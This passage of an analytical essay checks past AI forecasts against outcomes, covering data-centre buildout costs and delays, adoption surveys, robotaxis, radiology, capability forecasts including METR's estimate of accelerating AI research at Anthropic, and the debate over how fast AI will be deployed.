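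Nobody outside the companies can yet compare the costs. Epoch AI lists $31.2 billion for Abilene, $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 and, in its *AI data centers updates*, $39.3 billion for New Carlisle. Each figure works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, although the sites have different owners, chips and cooling. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the same cost per gigawatt. This suggests that Epoch AI calculates cost mainly from power. If so, the figures can't show whether a project ran over budget, and finding out would require the owners' accounts.

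### First plants or repeated units

Abilene consists of eight similar buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. The first took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. The second followed three months later, the next two in May 2026, and two more by September. Builders can correct a mistake in one building before they finish the next, and the chips come from factories that make them by the million. Data centres are therefore more like the chemical plants without new process steps, which came much nearer to their design capacity than plants with new steps.

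The power supply is less standard. Each site needs its own substation, turbines or grid connection, and its own permits. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of a data centre in New Mexico a force majeure notice, which says that events outside a company's control may excuse it from a contract. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) gives energy delays as the reason. Epoch AI expects the site to become one of the world's largest, at 1,750 MW in 2028.

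The *mature-plant assumption* is therefore a smaller error for data centers than it was for cellulosic ethanol. It matters more when a forecaster assumes that every announced site will get power as quickly as the sites that already have it. Epoch AI tracks a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so its record leaves out most projects that fail early.

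Counts that include announced projects look much worse. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so a site that hadn't started by February was unlikely to open by December. TechSpot reported that at least 16 GW was due by the end of 2026 but only about 5 GW was under construction, and that only about half of recent projects were meeting their completion dates. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 had not begun construction.

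SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data centre forecasts, rejects the claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 faces delay. It says rival estimates treat press releases as real projects and misjudge construction schedules, though it accepts that delays and cancellations occur. If it is right about the press releases, many of the "delayed" gigawatts were never going to be built, which is still a reason to discount announcements.

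*Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite data firm SynMax, studied 138 projects and found that building times had fallen by five months for those that broke ground. But Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a Financial Times report, based on SynMax data, that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their dates by more than three months. The companies deny this. Both findings can be true, because a builder that cuts its time from 21 months to 16 is still late if it promised 12.

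A reader can correct a capacity forecast by checking what stage each site has reached. Sites with buildings up and power connected have slipped by months, while sites that have only been announced may never open. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is between these stages. Cleanview lists a target of the second half of 2026 for the campus's first building and says most of the capacity will probably arrive in 2027. Epoch AI expects the last building in November 2028, partly because it adds six months for fitting out after construction ends.

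### How fast total capacity grows

Delays at individual sites haven't stopped total capacity from growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If the 2.5-fold rate continued for three years, companies would be adding nearly 16 times as much per quarter as now. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate instead would expect 216 times as much.

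The largest single sites have grown faster. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the largest site would have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. The projects under way fall short of that. In June, Epoch AI projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million by then, but in October it cut its projection for the finished site to 2.25 million. Large sites take one to three and a half years to reach 1 GW, so any other site that could be the largest in late 2027 should already be visible in satellite images. The capacity of the largest site will probably grow more slowly than its past trend, even if total capacity keeps to its own trend.

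Financing may also slow the buildout. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once spending exceeds cash flow, the companies have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors, who will want to know who will use the chips.

### Who pays for the chips

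Under the plant formula from the start, the capital cost of an hour of computing depends heavily on how much the data centre is used. Epoch AI's 2025 breakdown assigns about two thirds of a data centre's cost to IT hardware, or about $21.3 billion of Abilene's $31.2 billion. If the hardware lasts five years, the rest lasts 20, and investors want a 7.5% return, the capital charge is about $6.2 billion a year. That is about 70 cents per H100-equivalent hour if the site runs all the time, and $1.40 at half use. If better chips make the hardware obsolete after three years, the full-use figure rises to about $1.03. Power, staff and repairs are extra.

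So far, demand has kept up. Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and paid extra to rent more. Its revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized, more than two and a half times the top of the range Reuters had reported a year earlier. That range was a forecast from an interested party, and it was far too low.

The *interested forecaster* check is still useful, but this shows that an interest can make a forecast either too optimistic or too cautious. A start-up with nothing to sell needs an optimistic date to attract its first investors, while a company with large sales gains more by setting targets it can beat, because investors punish it for missing them.

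One good year doesn't settle the forecasts for 2030 either. Altman expected OpenAI to end 2025 with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion. To reach $200 billion five years later, it has to grow by about 58% every year. That is much slower than AI companies have grown recently, but the last doublings will need far more customers than the first, and those customers must pay enough to cover the capital charge. Leaving them out of a forecast is the *assumed demand* error.

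### How many people use it

Gartner's 80% forecast is due this year, and whether it comes true depends on what counts as an enterprise using AI. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, mostly of managers in larger firms, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but nearly two thirds said they had not begun to extend it across the company. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of businesses of all sizes, found about 18% using AI at the start of 2026.

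The Census figures also contain a *changed unit*. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% in autumn 2025, while the question covered only AI used to produce goods and services. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. A chart that joined the two series would show adoption almost doubling in a few months, mostly because of the new wording. Firms' own forecasts were fairly accurate. In early 2024 their answers implied that 6.6% would be using AI by that autumn, and about 6% were.

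Gallup reported in January 2026 that 12% of US workers used AI at work every day, 26% used it at least a few times a week, and 49% never used it. Reaching half the workforce in about three years is fast for any technology. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, gave a much higher figure that people often quote, estimating that about 80% of US workers could see AI affect at least a tenth of their tasks. But the paper measured what AI might be able to help with and gave no date, so treating it as an adoption forecast would be another *scenario read as prediction*.

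Access doesn't guarantee use either. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor added. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. A forecast that multiplied the number of pupils with access by the benefit per user would have been far too high, as the forecasts of gene therapy patients were. The trial provides little evidence about how much the tutor helps pupils who use it often.

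### Self-driving cars

Some forecasts for self-driving cars, an early example of AI deployment, are now old enough to check. In September 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither forecast came close. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

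Waymo, Google's sister company, got furthest. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so the people who predicted a first product in 2020 were right, but the service is much smaller than Waymo projected. In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced that up to 20,000 cars, built in the first two years of production, could provide a million trips a day. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, or about 57,000 a day, which is 6% of the 2018 figure. The company has aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which would still be only a seventh of the 2018 figure.

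The 2018 announcement also assumed 50 trips a day for each car. Waymo recalled about 3,070 cars for a software fault in December 2025, and if that was roughly the whole fleet, each car made about 19 trips a day. In 2021 Waymo's chief executive compared the price of an equipped car to that of a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. If that means $150,000, spread over five years at 7.5%, the capital charge is about $37,000 a year, or $2 a trip at 50 trips a day and more than $5 at 19. Cleaning, charging, repairs and remote staff add to both figures.

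The cars worked well enough for the service to grow several-fold in two years, so the delay doesn't prove the technology failed. Waymo also had to map each city, win permission from regulators, build depots and buy the cars. The forecasts of 2016 and 2019 didn't account for the work needed to turn a working car into a working business.

### Radiologists

In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, a period that ended in October 2026.

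The number of jobs rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in September 2025 that US hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay had risen 48% since 2015. Software was available to hospitals, since US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Hinton later said that he had been speaking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

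Hinton was partly right about image analysis. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, breast screening with AI support found more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and cut reading work by 44%. But one study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that, each radiologist could handle at most 1.56 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.64). If cheaper, faster reading led doctors to order 56% more scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. Hinton went from one task to a whole job without counting the remaining work or the extra demand.

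### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too pessimistic in recent years. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on AI tests a year ahead. For a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best model to score 12.7% in June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. On a broad multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

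In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups for the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records said 2.3%, and AI specialists said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The specialists did better than the forecasters but still did badly. Experts had also been too cautious in their energy forecasts.

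Within sixteen months of the Olympiad result, AI had moved beyond competition problems to open conjectures. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

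Forecasts that extend past trends have also been too low. METR first found that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months. Over one year, the first rate gives a 3.3-fold increase and the second nearly 11-fold, so extending the original trend would have given a forecast too low by a factor of about three. The post cautions that METR's tasks are all coding tasks, which developers concentrate on.

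This record covers only a few years, and earlier forecasts were often much too bold. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent forecasters may be cautious partly because of such failures.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark trend behind the estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times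 when METR includes other developers' models.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and it found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these findings. Two weeks later, METR researchers judged that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also improving rapidly in public models and were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

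### What sets the pace of use

AI capabilities have advanced faster than forecast, while deployment has mostly been slower than forecast, and people disagree about whether that gap will last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect it to last. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They think such limits can change, and want institutions to reform so that, for example, trials run faster. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

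The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI will remove the obstacles to its own use. An AI that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than a tool that does a third of one. It could write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff, prepare permit applications and help design its successor. Kapoor and colleagues attribute a strong form of this view to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century of progress within a few years, and to some of the industry's harshest critics. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

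Both sides have an interest in the answer. AI companies need customers soon to pay for their chips. Kapoor and colleagues announced their position along with a new research organisation, STABL, whose programme depends on it.

The histories of self-driving cars and radiology favour Kapoor and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the software did one task and couldn't help a hospital or a city adapt. METR's findings favour the other side, but they come from a single company, and few hospitals, schools or power companies resemble it. Its employees build AI for a living, computers can often check their work, and they don't need anyone's permission to change how they work.

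Spending shows the same division. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, far faster than the share of US firms using AI could have risen, so much of the increase must have come from existing customers. This is consistent with very fast deployment inside organisations that have already adapted and slow spread to the rest. If AI speeds its own deployment, the remaining organisations should start to catch up without years of preparation.

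Open-ended work offers another test. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that a computer can check and its results on long, messy ones. In their evaluation, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. The team plans to repeat the evaluation with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers within a year or two, AI will be able to do much of the work that organisations now have to do themselves. If reviewers keep rejecting them while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, progress in mathematics and coding will be a poor guide to use elsewhere.

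Data centres are a test of whether AI can speed up physical projects, because their owners have the best access to AI and the strongest reason to hurry. The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and power and permits have delayed other sites. If AI can shorten the work of engineers, suppliers and permit offices, campuses that break ground in 2027 should open much faster, with power connected on time.
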